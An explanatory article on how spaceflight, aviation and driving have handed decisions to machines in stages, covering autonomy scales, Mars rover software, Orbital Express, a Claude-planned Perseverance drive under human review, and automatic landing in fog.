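# Graduated autonomy: how spaceflight, aviation and driving hand decisions to machines, and whether AI oversight can follow

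## What does it mean to give a machine control in stages?

Graduated autonomy means giving a machine more authority in steps, where evidence from each step must justify the next. Engineers have used it for spacecraft, aircraft and cars. In all three, a wrong decision can destroy the vehicle or kill people, and no simulator or test track reproduces everything the machine will meet in service.

NASA's Mars rovers, for example, have carried AEGIS, a program that picks targets for closer study so that the rover doesn't have to wait for scientists on Earth to choose them. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes how operators first let AEGIS work through more and more of the steps of planning an observation, but not make the observation itself. This resembles what engineers call shadow mode, in which people record a machine's decisions and compare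 them with their own, but don't let them take effect. Once the operators had confidence in the plans, they let AEGIS carry out the observation. This kind of step need not involve new software, because the program is already choosing targets and the operators only have to let its choices move the instrument.

NASA separates automation, which follows "a pre-planned set of instructions", from autonomy, the capacity to achieve goals without external control. A rover that executes a list of drive commands from Earth is automated, while one that receives a destination and finds its own way around the rocks is, to that extent, autonomous. The partnership of NASA, the US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office for which Hobbs and colleagues wrote defines autonomy as "some level of decision-making authority that resides within the system". This definition suits staged delegation better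 because people can grant, limit and take back authority, which they cannot do with a capacity.

"Autonomy" has no settled meaning. The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the Secretary of Defense, traces the term's use in engineering to the spinning-ball governor on steam engines. It states that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the familiar levels of driving automation, avoids the term because, it says, even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands.

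### Three scales

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out the best-known early scale, with ten levels for dividing the work of finding and handling objects underwater between a human operator and a computer. In the version that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

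The line between levels 5 and 6 matters most for oversight. At level 5 a human is in the loop, and the machine waits for that person's approval before it acts. Above level 5 a human is at most on the loop, watching while the machine acts by itself and able to intervene. Between levels 7 and 9 the computer's power to act hardly changes, but the person knows less about what it has done, and someone who does not hear of an action cannot stop the next one.

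A single number also has to cover everything the machine does, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. AEGIS in its planning-only phase would score high on the first three and zero on the fourth. A simple autopilot is nearly the reverse, since the pilot chooses the altitude and the machine flies to it. Spaceflight engineers still use this division. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025) includes a scheme for crewed deep-space vehicles with six levels for each of four very similar functions. Parasuraman and his co-authors also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can give the operator new coordination work, a point that later critics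 of scales took up.

The driving scale has six levels, and the upper ones differ in who provides the fallback. The fallback is whoever or whatever takes over when the machine cannot continue, and the safe state they aim for. For a car, that state is usually a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. SAE International calls it the "minimal risk condition". The scale also refers to the operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks in which people allow the machine to act. Driving rules call this the "operational design domain".

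| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system (one of the two each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
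| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 3, the person need not watch the road but must respond when the system asks for help, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, explained the boundary between Levels 3 and 4 with the example of a failure on a bridge that has no shoulder. A Level 3 car may well be able to pull over by itself on an ordinary road, but it cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere it is designed to operate, so a person must remain available. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state without help.

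The manufacturer assigns these roles, and they stay the same whatever people do in practice. Under SAE International's definition, someone who has fallen asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the fallback. Such labels help settle who was supposed to act, but they are not evidence that anyone will.

### Four ways to have "more autonomy"

Giving a machine control in stages can mean several things, as docking in orbit shows. Suppose a small spacecraft is approaching a satellite to repair it. Its software proposes manoeuvres, and an operator on the ground picks one. The engineers could hand over more decisions, so that the software also chooses when to approach and from which side. They could widen the operating domain from satellites that hold still to satellites that tumble. They could stop requiring the operator's approval and let the spacecraft fly the manoeuvre it chooses while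 the operator watches. Or they could change none of this and let the spacecraft come close enough that a bad engine burn would cause a collision before anyone could abort.

Each of these changes can happen without the others, and test engineers use this. Hobbs and colleagues describe a stage of testing in which two real spacecraft might fly 50 km apart while their software behaves as if the distance were 1 km. The software makes the decisions it would make in a close approach, but the extra 49 km leaves room to recover from a mistake.

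The driving levels blur some of this, as SAE International acknowledges. For simplicity, the standard combines the division of roles between person and machine with the operating domain in one set of numbers. As a result, a higher level doesn't always require more capable technology. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. SAE therefore calls for stating the operating domain every time a level is given, but newspaper accounts of "Level 4 cars" seldom do this.

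People who debate how to control autonomous weapons have arrived at a similar set of options. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews a proposal with three policies. "Boxed" autonomy confines the system to an operating domain, "denied" autonomy puts every critical event under a person's control, and "supervised" autonomy has people monitor the system and step in when necessary. Neither these policies nor the three scales above grade how reversible an action is, although that often determines how much harm a mistake does.

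### Trust and the readiness grid

Before each step, somebody has to decide that the machine is ready for it. That decision can rest on trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on the machine when something is at stake, or on trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine. Hobbs and colleagues define trustworthiness as the machine's real competence given "the extent of the authority it has been granted" and the consequences of what it might do. On this definition, the same software can be trustworthy for one job and untrustworthy for a larger one, so a good record with little authority is only partial evidence of how the machine will do with more.

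People can trust a machine too much and use it where it is unsuited, or trust it too little and leave a good one unused. Hobbs and colleagues review research that suggests people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, then quickly lose faith when it errs. One pilot in a study of cockpit automation thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Operators with too much to do will rely even on an aid they distrust, so using a machine does not prove that they trust it.

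Hobbs and colleagues created the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, which rate a system from 1 to 9 on both technical readiness and trust. Technical readiness starts with an idea that nobody has coded and ends with successful operation on several missions. The trust level depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable: the designer at levels 1 and 2, a tester at levels 3 and 4, an operator at levels 5 to 8, and the whole community of operators at level 9. Operators judge the system first in simulation and eventually in real operations, including conditions known to provoke errors. High trust combined with low readiness indicates overconfidence, and the reverse indicates underconfidence.

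In space projects, according to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, overconfidence means giving immature technology a mission-critical task, which raises the risk of failure, while underconfidence mainly wastes resources. This difference favours caution on the Moon. It may not hold on the road, where keeping a machine idle leads to more deaths if the machine drives more safely than the person it would replace.

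The grid is useful because it requires a project to consider the operators as well as the code, but it is still a rough measure. The software criterion for readiness level 7 repeats the one for level 3 word for word and requires only early prototypes, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. This looks like an editing mistake, and Hobbs and colleagues expect further research to refine the trust criteria. A deeper limit is that the trust axis measures acceptance, and a whole community of operators can accept a system that has avoided failure so far only by luck. Protection against that has to come from the readiness axis and from the requirement that operators see the system in conditions where it is likely to fail.

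### The case against levels, and the reply

The sharpest criticism of level scales came from the US Defense Science Board, which reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and recommended that the Pentagon stop using such levels. The board objected partly because Sheridan had meant his levels to describe how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment, but the military services had turned them into roadmaps, with each level a goal for the next vehicle.

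The Board thought that levels of autonomy described vehicles inaccurately and were harmful as a plan for developing them. A mission consists of many functions running at once, some with a human in the loop and others fully delegated. The mixture changes between take-off, transit and landing, so no single level describes the whole vehicle. A programme that aims for the next level also concentrates on what the computer can do, although the result depends on the computer and its operators together. The Board linked this focus to brittle designs that needed extra staff to cover the gaps, and to neglect of the displays that let operators check what the machine was doing. The human's job had changed from flying the vehicle to supervising it, but nobody had designed the new job. The Board wanted designers to replace levels with a statement of what the human and the computer each do, for each function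 and each phase of a mission.

It is harder to say how much of the damage the scales themselves caused. The Board was generalising from programmes it had reviewed, and it also reported that the services had rushed unmanned systems into combat without adequate training or support, which would produce some of the same failures. The point about description holds even if the scales caused little of the damage.

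SAE International accepts much of this. Its levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking. SAE also says that the numbers are names and imply no ranking by merit, sophistication or "order of deployment". Readers still rank them, and a 2022 commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society calls the levels "widely (mis)cited". Even careful authors misuse them. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* matches the driving levels to the trust levels of the readiness grid, although the driving levels describe a division of labour and the trust levels measure confidence. The paper does call the match inexact.

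The best argument for keeping levels is that laws and safety statistics need fixed terms. A legislator writing a rule about who must take over, or an analyst comparing crash records, has to specify which systems count, and a phrase like "Level 3 and above" does that. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported. A working draft from the International Organization for Standardization, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, relies on the same definitions for judging safety records after deployment. Other fields have their own scales. European aviation regulators sort AI applications into three levels, railways grade their trains, and researchers have proposed levels for AI agents.

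The reply succeeds for that purpose. The Defense Science Board objected to levels as a plan for building machines, so they can still serve as a shared vocabulary as long as nobody mistakes them for a plan or a certificate. SAE International says explicitly that no set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and its level doesn't change when the company removes the driver.

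## How were spacecraft allowed to act without waiting for Earth?

Distance forced spacecraft engineers to delegate decisions early. A radio signal can take up to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so an operator sees a rover rolling towards a ledge up to 22 minutes late, and a command to stop takes just as long to arrive. Operators are also out of touch most of the time, so a rover that waited for instructions at every rock would spend most of its time stopped. According to *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification*, operators normally send a Mars rover commands every one to three days, and a lander on Jupiter's moon Europa could lose contact for 42 hours at a stretch.

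Uncrewed spacecraft were also easier to trust with decisions because, far from Earth, they can usually destroy only themselves. A failure loses money and scientific results, but it endangers people only once machines start working beside astronauts or their habitats. The financial loss can still be large, since NASA spent more than two billion dollars on the Perseverance rover and nobody can go to Mars to repair it.

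Mission managers resisted handing control to spacecraft even where distance from Earth was a reason to do so. Most of what spacecraft have done on their own is carry out commands that people wrote beforehand. *Trusted Autonomy for Space Flight Systems*, a paper by Freed and colleagues at NASA and its contractors, reports that managers usually considered software that makes higher-level decisions an unacceptable risk and chose not to fly it.

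Freed and his co-authors thought this distrust was easy to understand. Such software makes decisions too complex for conventional programs, so its behaviour is hard to inspect. It tends to come either from a research group, whose code seldom meets flight standards, or from a team that built it for a single mission, which is then its first real use. Makers of airliner automation can test it on many flights before it enters service. More faults appear afterwards, but pilots can take over within moments and cutting a flight short does little harm, whereas a spacecraft has no pilot and usually cannot turn back.

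The paper suggests that a long history of use by many different users may be the best basis for trusting complex software. New spacecraft software can get that history only by flying, but managers won't fly software that lacks it.

### Remote Agent

The most famous attempt to solve this problem was Remote Agent, which flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) describes it as a system that combined planning, execution and fault diagnosis, all based on models of the spacecraft. Its designers meant it to control the probe for the whole mission, from 1998 to 2001, but managers cut this to partial control during two weeks when nothing critical was planned. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the 1999 experiment lasted 48 hours.

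During the flight, a deadlock stopped the part of Remote Agent that carried out plans, and people on the ground had to deal with the problem. In a deadlock, two tasks running at the same time each wait for the other, so neither can continue. A deadlock may depend on tiny differences in timing, so testers can run a scenario many times without triggering it.

Before the launch, researchers had found faults of this kind by applying model checking to the code that managed resources in Remote Agent's executive. In model checking, a program works through the possible orders of events in a model of the software. Freed reports that the researchers found five concurrency errors (errors in how simultaneous tasks interact) that extensive conventional testing had missed. The deadlock in flight was the same sort of error in a different part of the software. A follow-up study concluded that more automated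 tools would have made model checking less work and would very likely have caught the deadlock.

More hours of the same tests might have done little good, because the fault depended on timing that the tests rarely produced. The engineers needed a different kind of check, applied to all of the code. The managers' caution did limit the damage, because a probe with no urgent task can wait while people work out what went wrong.

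Later planners ran mostly on smaller and simpler spacecraft. Reich and Chien list CASPER, a planner that ran for 14 months on the miniature satellite IPEX and for more than 12 years on Earth Observing One, where it became part of normal operations. They consider Perseverance a much more complex and valuable mission than any of these. Perseverance's planner was new software, so the earlier experience carried over mainly through people and methods.

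### Orbital Express

Orbital Express, a 2007 mission in Earth orbit, is the clearest example of people giving a spacecraft authority in steps. Boeing and DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to show that one satellite could find, catch and service another without a pilot. They launched ASTRO, a servicing craft with a robotic arm, together with a client satellite called NextSat. Between March and July, ASTRO practised pumping fluid to NextSat, swapping batteries and other replaceable units, and flying away and returning to catch it.

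The team controlled how much ASTRO could do on its own with authority-to-proceed points, programmed stops where the spacecraft waited for an operator's permission to continue. At the lowest of the mission's four levels of autonomy, ASTRO stopped between each scripted command and the next. The operators compared the data from each operation with their simulations' predictions and removed stops as the mission went on.

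| Level | Authority-to-proceed points | Operations at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Between every scripted command | Joining the couplers, fluid transfer and battery transfer, in the opening scenario |
| 2 | Fewer | Transfers of fluid and replaceable units, in Scenario 1 |
| 3 | Fewer still | Transfers of fluid and replaceable units, in Scenarios 2 and 7 |
| 4 | None | Flying around NextSat and catching it, in Scenario 5; the whole of Scenario 8 |

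The team set autonomy levels for each task, and the levels did not rise steadily. ASTRO flew around NextSat and caught it without any stops in Scenario 5, but the team put some stops back for the transfers in Scenario 7. Setting levels by task is close to what the Defense Science Board wanted instead of a single level for a whole vehicle. The team gave the spacecraft more authority over each task as the results came in, then joined the tasks into longer sequences.

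Where it could, it also tested the machine's decisions in conditions where a mistake would be harmless. Before the scenarios began, the operators had the arm approach NextSat, guided by its own cameras, but did not let it take hold, so that they could first compare its movements with the simulation.

Scenario 8 combined all the steps. ASTRO detached from NextSat, moved away, came back, flew around it and approached. The arm caught NextSat and drew it in, and ASTRO then transferred propellant and a battery. With no authority-to-proceed points left in the sequence, people on the ground went from being in the loop to being on the loop, and only watched.

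Operators still had a large part in the mission. A ground program called ASPEN helped draw up the long-term and daily plans, which the operators checked and edited. ASTRO gained the authority to decide whether one step had gone well enough to begin the next, and how to respond if it had not.

*A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* gives the gradual approach some of the credit for the mission's success and proposes a similar series of phases for robots on the Moon. The gradual approach plausibly helped, but no second Orbital Express flew without the early levels for comparison. There were also few trials. Between the lowest level and full autonomy, the arm made seven battery transfers and seven operations guided by its cameras, including two captures of NextSat in free flight. A machine with a one-in-three chance of failing each attempt would still complete seven in a row about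 6% of the time.

However, the operators learned much more than a count of successes shows. A close match between the arm's motion and a detailed prediction throughout an operation is better evidence that the engineers understand the machine than success alone. Comparing the motion with the prediction can also expose a problem before it causes a failure. This may be why a team with so few trials could reasonably move on, although the argument depends on how well the simulation represents future conditions.

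### Driving and aiming a laser on Mars

Operators have handed jobs to Mars rovers one at a time, beginning with driving. Sojourner, which landed in 1997, could avoid hazards as it drove between points that operators on Earth had chosen. Its successors Spirit and Opportunity introduced AutoNav, software that finds a path around obstacles to a goal, and later rovers have carried improved versions. Perseverance no longer has to stop while the software studies the ground and plans a path. AutoNav did 88% of the driving in Perseverance's first year.

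Operators set AutoNav's destination and draw keep-out zones around ground where they suspect serious hazards. Within those limits, the rover may change its path considerably. In effect, the operators define a new operating domain for each drive. This restriction also makes testing more manageable, because engineers don't have to show that AutoNav can handle every slope and sand trap on Mars.

Over several years, Perseverance's operators gave AutoNav new capabilities and let it drive in a wider range of conditions. In June 2023, they sent the rover into a boulder field much denser than anything it had encountered before, because a detour would have taken weeks. One of AutoNav's developers had sometimes thought the obstacle courses for the rover's twin on Earth were excessive, but he changed his mind after the crossing. Experience has continued to accumulate, and NASA (2026) announced that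 on 11 October Perseverance had driven farther than any other vehicle on another world.

AEGIS, the target-selection program whose planning-only phase was an early example of shadow mode, raised a different safety problem. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, an instrument that vaporises the surface of rock with a laser and analyses the light given off. ChemCam sits on a mast from which much of the rover is visible, so a badly aimed shot could damage the rover. Before AEGIS, people on Earth checked every target for this danger. They could not do this in time if the rover chose a target after a drive, before any pictures had reached Earth.

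The engineers responded by giving AEGIS its own test to exclude any target that would put the rover in the path of the laser. They also kept the older system-level checks that the mission team already trusted, so an error in the new software would have to get past those checks before it could do harm. Finally, they changed the operators' procedures so that staff could show in advance that AEGIS's observations would be safe.

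AEGIS had run as an experiment on the rover Opportunity, and much of the code was the same, which reassured Curiosity's engineers. Most of the ChemCam team had not worked on Opportunity, and they wanted separate analysis and tests. They had good reason. On Opportunity, AEGIS had pointed a camera rather than a laser, so its record there was evidence that it could find interesting rocks, but little evidence that it would avoid hitting the rover with a laser.

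AEGIS has since chosen suitable targets more than 93% of the time. In one reassuring failure, the camera photographed the sky after a fault in the mast. AEGIS searched the image for rocks, found none, and stopped without pointing the instrument or firing the laser. On Perseverance, operators began with a basic set of AEGIS options and enabled more once they were used to the program. Most of the scientists who use it are not experts in autonomy, so specialists prepare a few standard settings for them, which removes one source of mistakes.

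### Perseverance's onboard planner

AutoNav and AEGIS each do one job, but the onboard planner manages the rover's whole day. On 5 October 2023, Perseverance's operators began to let it decide when to start activities, heat the motors and put the rover to sleep. Earlier Mars rovers had followed fixed timetables, and human planners allowed generous margins for each task because a drained battery or a cold motor could be dangerous. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of Curiosity in which activities took on average 28% less time than planners had set aside. When an activity finished early, the rover had to wait for the next item on the timetable.

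With the new system, people specify what the rover should do, when each activity may happen, and conditions such as taking pictures only after a drive has ended. The planner fits the activities into the day. It starts them sooner if earlier work finishes early, delays them if a motor is still too cold, and reschedules when events differ enough from the plan. Scientists still control what each observation includes and the period in which it may take place.

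The engineers gave up some performance to keep the planner easy to check. It takes activities in order of priority, puts each one in a slot that meets its conditions, and never goes back to look for a better arrangement. This can produce a worse schedule, but it requires little computation from the rover's slow computer, and the engineers proved that the calculation always finishes. They also rejected a feature that would have predicted the planner's running time and used the spare seconds, because they thought the gain was too small to justify the extra code and testing.

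Even a simple planner like the rover's can produce too many different schedules for engineers to test them all. It re-evaluates the schedule about 16 times in an average sol, or Martian day, and sometimes as many as 55. Each new schedule depends on temperatures, battery charge and how long earlier tasks took. The engineers therefore divided the planner's work into separate capabilities, such as heating or waking the rover, and wrote tests for each. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 groups of tests covered 154 requirements for the first release.

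Waiting also let the engineers test the new software with real data from Mars. By the time of the main tests, Perseverance had spent about 500 sols there under the old system. The engineers converted timetables the rover had actually followed into plans for the new software and ran them in simulation, with realistic temperatures and task durations. Reich and Chien explain that the team dropped its plan for formal tests with random variations because the real data was more useful, but that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in charge at landing, when the rover had no record of operating on Mars.

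The planner was new to Mars, but since the landing, operators had built their daily plans with a ground tool that used the same scheduling logic. They could correct its schedules before sending anything to the rover. This resembles shadow mode, except that people used the program's proposals in their work. They learned how the scheduler behaved before it had any authority, but they could not learn how it would perform when something unexpected happened on Mars.

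The first trials on the rover itself took place between May and July 2023 and grew in scope (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*). In the first, the planner controlled Perseverance for about 30 minutes and scheduled only dummy activities that moved no machinery. Operators tested whether the planner could start tasks early or late, stop one that ran too long, and hand back control. In the second trial, the planner still ran dummy activities but also handled radio contacts, sleep and heating. In the third, it ran the rover for an entire sol of real engineering and science. The team then held a full rehearsal on Earth in August, with the normal staff and a nearly identical rover.

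More than 150 people attended training sessions, and a specialist in the planner sat with the operations team for about the first six months. Earlier exercises had included switching between the old and new methods, but the team did not want to maintain both indefinitely, because staff would have to know two systems and might confuse them. Before introducing the new system, the team therefore made sure it could handle every normal kind of work.

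The first release kept activities in the order people had chosen. The planner could only stretch, shrink or move them, which Waldram compares to an accordion. Once operators had seen it save energy, they trusted it, and their attitude became "this thing works and it's better than what we had before". Apart from urgent corrections, the main goal was then to lift the first release's restrictions. The second release let the planner reorder activities, extend drives and add optional observations if there was time and energy to spare. Some of the software's abilities have never been switched on because their benefit did not justify the work of checking them.

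By early 2025, staff had filed 25 incident reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission. Waldram attributes between one and two of them to the planner's flight software, using a half for a case with several causes. Others came from heating data prepared on the ground or from differences between the ground model and the rover. None led the team to suspend the planner. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, and no anomaly had made operators go back to the old method.

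The planner's benefit is harder to measure than its reliability. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reported in October on a paper that found an increase of more than 10% in the rover's science productivity. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, also report a significant fall in idle time. An informal analysis that Chien presented in 2025 found that the planner ran 96% of the optional activities on its list, which added about 7.7% to the required activities. That figure leaves out a gain that Chien considers more valuable. When the rover ends the day with more charge, it needs fewer recharging days and finishes its main work sooner.

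These figures depend on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done under the old system, because the same day on Mars can't be repeated with each system. Several of the people who report the results also helped build the planner. Even so, the evidence for the switch is strong by the standards of spaceflight, and most of it came from Perseverance itself on Mars. It is weaker evidence for giving the planner a new kind of authority, such as choosing which scientific questions to pursue.

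### Drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates Perseverance, used a very different kind of AI to plan two of the rover's drives. Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, the positions the rover should pass through along its route. For the drives on 8 and 10 December, a generative AI system that can interpret images did this work. Particle News, a news aggregator, identifies the system as Anthropic's Claude and gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. The system worked from images taken from Mars orbit and from models of the terrain's height.

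Claude produced a proposal on Earth for people to review, and never controlled the rover directly. Engineers also ran the resulting commands through a digital twin, a detailed simulation of Perseverance, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to see whether the drive would be safe and compatible with the rover's software. They sent the commands to Mars only after these checks. This is at most level 5 on Sheridan's scale, because the drive needed human approval.

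The engineers had to establish only that these two routes were safe, which they could do without knowing how Claude had planned them or whether it is a reliable planner in general. This was a sensible way to use a system whose reasoning is difficult to inspect, but it depends on people having time to examine each proposal and a simulation good enough to expose mistakes. Two successful drives are also far too few to justify dropping the checks.

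Moving such a system onto a spacecraft, with no review on Earth, would require much more. Perseverance's planner follows fairly simple rules, which made it possible to prove that it always finishes and to test its separate capabilities. The programme for *Too Distant, Too Uncertain, Too Unforgiving*, an October 2026 short course at Caltech's Keck Institute for Space Studies, included a JPL talk on the limits of current testing methods and the difficulty of assuring more intelligent systems.

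### When people are at risk

Machines on the International Space Station are allowed to act on their own in some situations, even though a mistake could injure the crew. If a fire breaks out or the air becomes toxic, the station automatically closes the ventilation valves between modules to stop the contamination from spreading. It also switches to a backup if its main control computer fails. These responses are simple, and waiting for a person could make the danger worse. Between 2008 and 2014, ESA's cargo ship, the Automated Transfer Vehicle, docked itself with the station, but the astronauts on the station could override it.

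Engineers have been slower to hand control of the station's robotic arms to software, which move heavy equipment and sometimes spacewalking astronauts. Between 2009 and 2019, the number of days on which ground staff operated the robots rose by 70%, and the commands they sent rose more than sevenfold. NASA first automated the planning. A program called ARMD works out paths that keep the arms away from the station's structure and writes procedures for flight controllers to carry out. As they gained confidence in it, they greatly reduced the checks on each plan.

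ARMD makes few mistakes, but they are often subtle, and only someone with expert knowledge of the robots and of mission planning is likely to notice them. NASA is still studying how much planning by hand new staff should learn before they may use the program. If they never learn it, fewer people will be able to find these mistakes.

The Canadian Space Agency and the company MDA Space went further with MAC, a computer on the station that helps plan robotic operations and carries them out. After successful demonstrations in 2022 and 2023, NASA began to use it for repetitive work such as powering up the robots. Because MAC is on board, the rules class every script it produces as flight software, and certified controllers must test each one in a detailed simulator. This testing reduces the risk but takes up much of the labour that automation was supposed to save. Freed and his co-authors had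 pointed out that partial automation can cost more than the original arrangement until people can remove the human interface altogether.

MAC must also stop often to request authority to proceed. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* warns that this safeguard has inadvertently made complacency more likely, a problem also seen in research on other supervisory jobs. An operator who approves one routine step after another may start to approve steps without checking them. MAC's layers of software and scripts can also make it hard for users to tell when and how to intervene after a failure.

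Orbital Express had different aims, and its team used frequent stops to collect evidence, then removed them within months. The station has kept its stops as a protection. A request for approval is useful only if the person has enough information and attention to refuse it, which becomes less likely as routine requests increase. Fewer stops, placed before the actions that are hardest to undo, might protect the station better, but the case for changing MAC would be stronger with measurements of how often operators catch a real fault at a stop.

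For decades, a range safety officer at sites such as Cape Canaveral watched the path of each rocket. If it strayed towards people, the officer sent a radio command that set off explosives on board and broke it up. An autonomous flight termination system moves this decision from the officer to computers on the rocket. They use satellite navigation and motion sensors to work out where the rocket is and where it is heading, and fire the explosives if it crosses a limit that safety staff loaded before the launch.

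SpaceX initially carried such a system in shadow mode on its Falcon 9 rockets, while the officer kept the power to destroy them. The company first relied on the autonomous system in February 2017, on a cargo flight to the space station. The system reacts faster than a chain of radar stations, people and radio transmitters, and it doesn't need a working link to the ground. People still decide where the limits lie, but they now do so before the launch rather than in the seconds after something goes wrong.

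Because most rockets stay on course, shadow flights mainly test whether the system would destroy a healthy rocket by mistake. Engineers must rely on simulated failures to test whether it would recognise a dangerous one. Shadow flights also cannot test what happens after the system decides to destroy a rocket. When SpaceX's much larger Starship lost control on its first full test flight, in April 2023, the autonomous system correctly fired its explosives, but they were not powerful enough to destroy the rocket promptly, and it tumbled for about 40 more seconds before breaking apart.

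### Hera at the asteroids

ESA's Hera spacecraft shows how good results can allow a mission to take a planned step early. Hera is studying the asteroid Didymos and its small moon Dimorphos, which NASA deliberately struck with a spacecraft in 2022 to change its orbit. In late 2026, Hera fired its thrusters to change course with no supervision from the ground, which ESA's *Deep space first* describes as a first for a European deep space mission.

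This is a sharp break from normal practice. According to ESA's *Finding Hera's way* (2026), the flight dynamics team normally measures a spacecraft's position and orbit as precisely as possible, calculates the next manoeuvre and prepares the commands. For Hera's arrival, ESA assigned more than 50 people to this work, about ten to a shift. They prepared a 93-minute braking burn for 15 October. At the end of November, the asteroids were 193.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took almost 11 minutes each way. By then Hera was so close to the asteroids that an error in its position mattered much more than it had during the cruise.

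ESA had expected to switch on Hera's fully autonomous mode only towards the end of the mission. GMV, the Spanish company that leads the consortium behind the spacecraft's guidance system, says two tests during the journey gave the agency enough confidence to use autonomous navigation from the start of operations at the asteroids, months earlier than planned. In the first, a few days after launch, the system had to find Earth and point at it. Later, as Hera flew past Mars, the engineers tested its navigation software with that planet as the target.

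GMV has an interest in presenting the decision as a sign of confidence in its work, but the tests were a good use of the journey. They tried the real cameras, computer and software in space when a wrong answer would have done little harm. However, they could not reproduce conditions at the asteroids. Earth and Mars are large, round and well mapped, whereas Hera's first close pictures showed Dimorphos tumbling chaotically, with one side flattened by a huge crater and hundreds of previously unknown boulders around the two asteroids. Under the original plan, Hera would have sent home most of its observations before navigating there alone. By starting early, ESA gains more from the system's autonomy but puts more of the mission at risk if the tests missed something.

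## Why can an airliner land itself but still need two pilots?

Since the 1960s, airliners have been able to land themselves with passengers on board, even in fog too thick for a pilot to land by eye. Regulators in Europe and the United States still require two pilots on every airline jet. An automatic landing is a short task that engineers can specify almost completely, and the airport, the airline and the crew all work to keep it that way. The rest of a flight is harder to specify.

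### Landing in fog

Britain had a strong reason to automate landing, because fog regularly closed its airports. In 1945 the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, whose engineers worked out most of the sequence that airliners still follow. In the instrument landing system, transmitters beside the runway send out two radio beams, one marking the centreline and the other the slope of the descent, and the autopilot follows both. Near the ground the slope beam becomes unreliable, so the aircraft uses a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. The autopilot then raises the nose to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre pilots call the flare.

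British regulators wanted automatic landing to be clearly safer than landing by human pilots. Pilots had roughly one fatal accident per million landings, so the regulators set a target of one per ten million.

On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident arriving at Heathrow made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. The system controlled only the flare, while the pilots kept the aircraft straight. The French Caravelle was the first airliner to win approval for landing in thick fog, in December 1968. The Trident followed in 1972 and gained approval for still thicker fog in 1975.

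Crews made most of the early automatic landings in clear weather, when a pilot could see the runway and take over. These landings were unusually good evidence of how the autopilot would perform in fog, because it relies on radio beams and a radio altimeter, which fog hardly affects. Fog reduces only the pilot's ability to take over. Clear-weather tests are weaker evidence for a car that steers by camera, because fog obscures the camera's view.

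Regulators divided low-visibility landings into categories, down to zero visibility. Each category has a decision height, at which the pilots must climb away unless they can see enough of the runway or its lights to continue. Each also has a minimum runway visual range, which is the distance a pilot can see along the runway, measured by instruments beside it.

| Category | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range | Who lands the aircraft |
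|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or higher | 550 m | Usually the pilot, by hand |
| II | 100 to 200 feet | 300 m | Pilot or autopilot |
| IIIA | Below 100 feet, or none | 175 m | Autopilot |
| IIIB | Below 50 feet, or none | 50 m | Autopilot, which usually also steers along the runway |
| IIIC | None | No limit | No airline uses it |

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets worldwide standards, has since merged the three parts of Category III, but pilots still use the old names. Category IIIC remained theoretical partly because, after landing in zero visibility, pilots would still have to find their way to the terminal.

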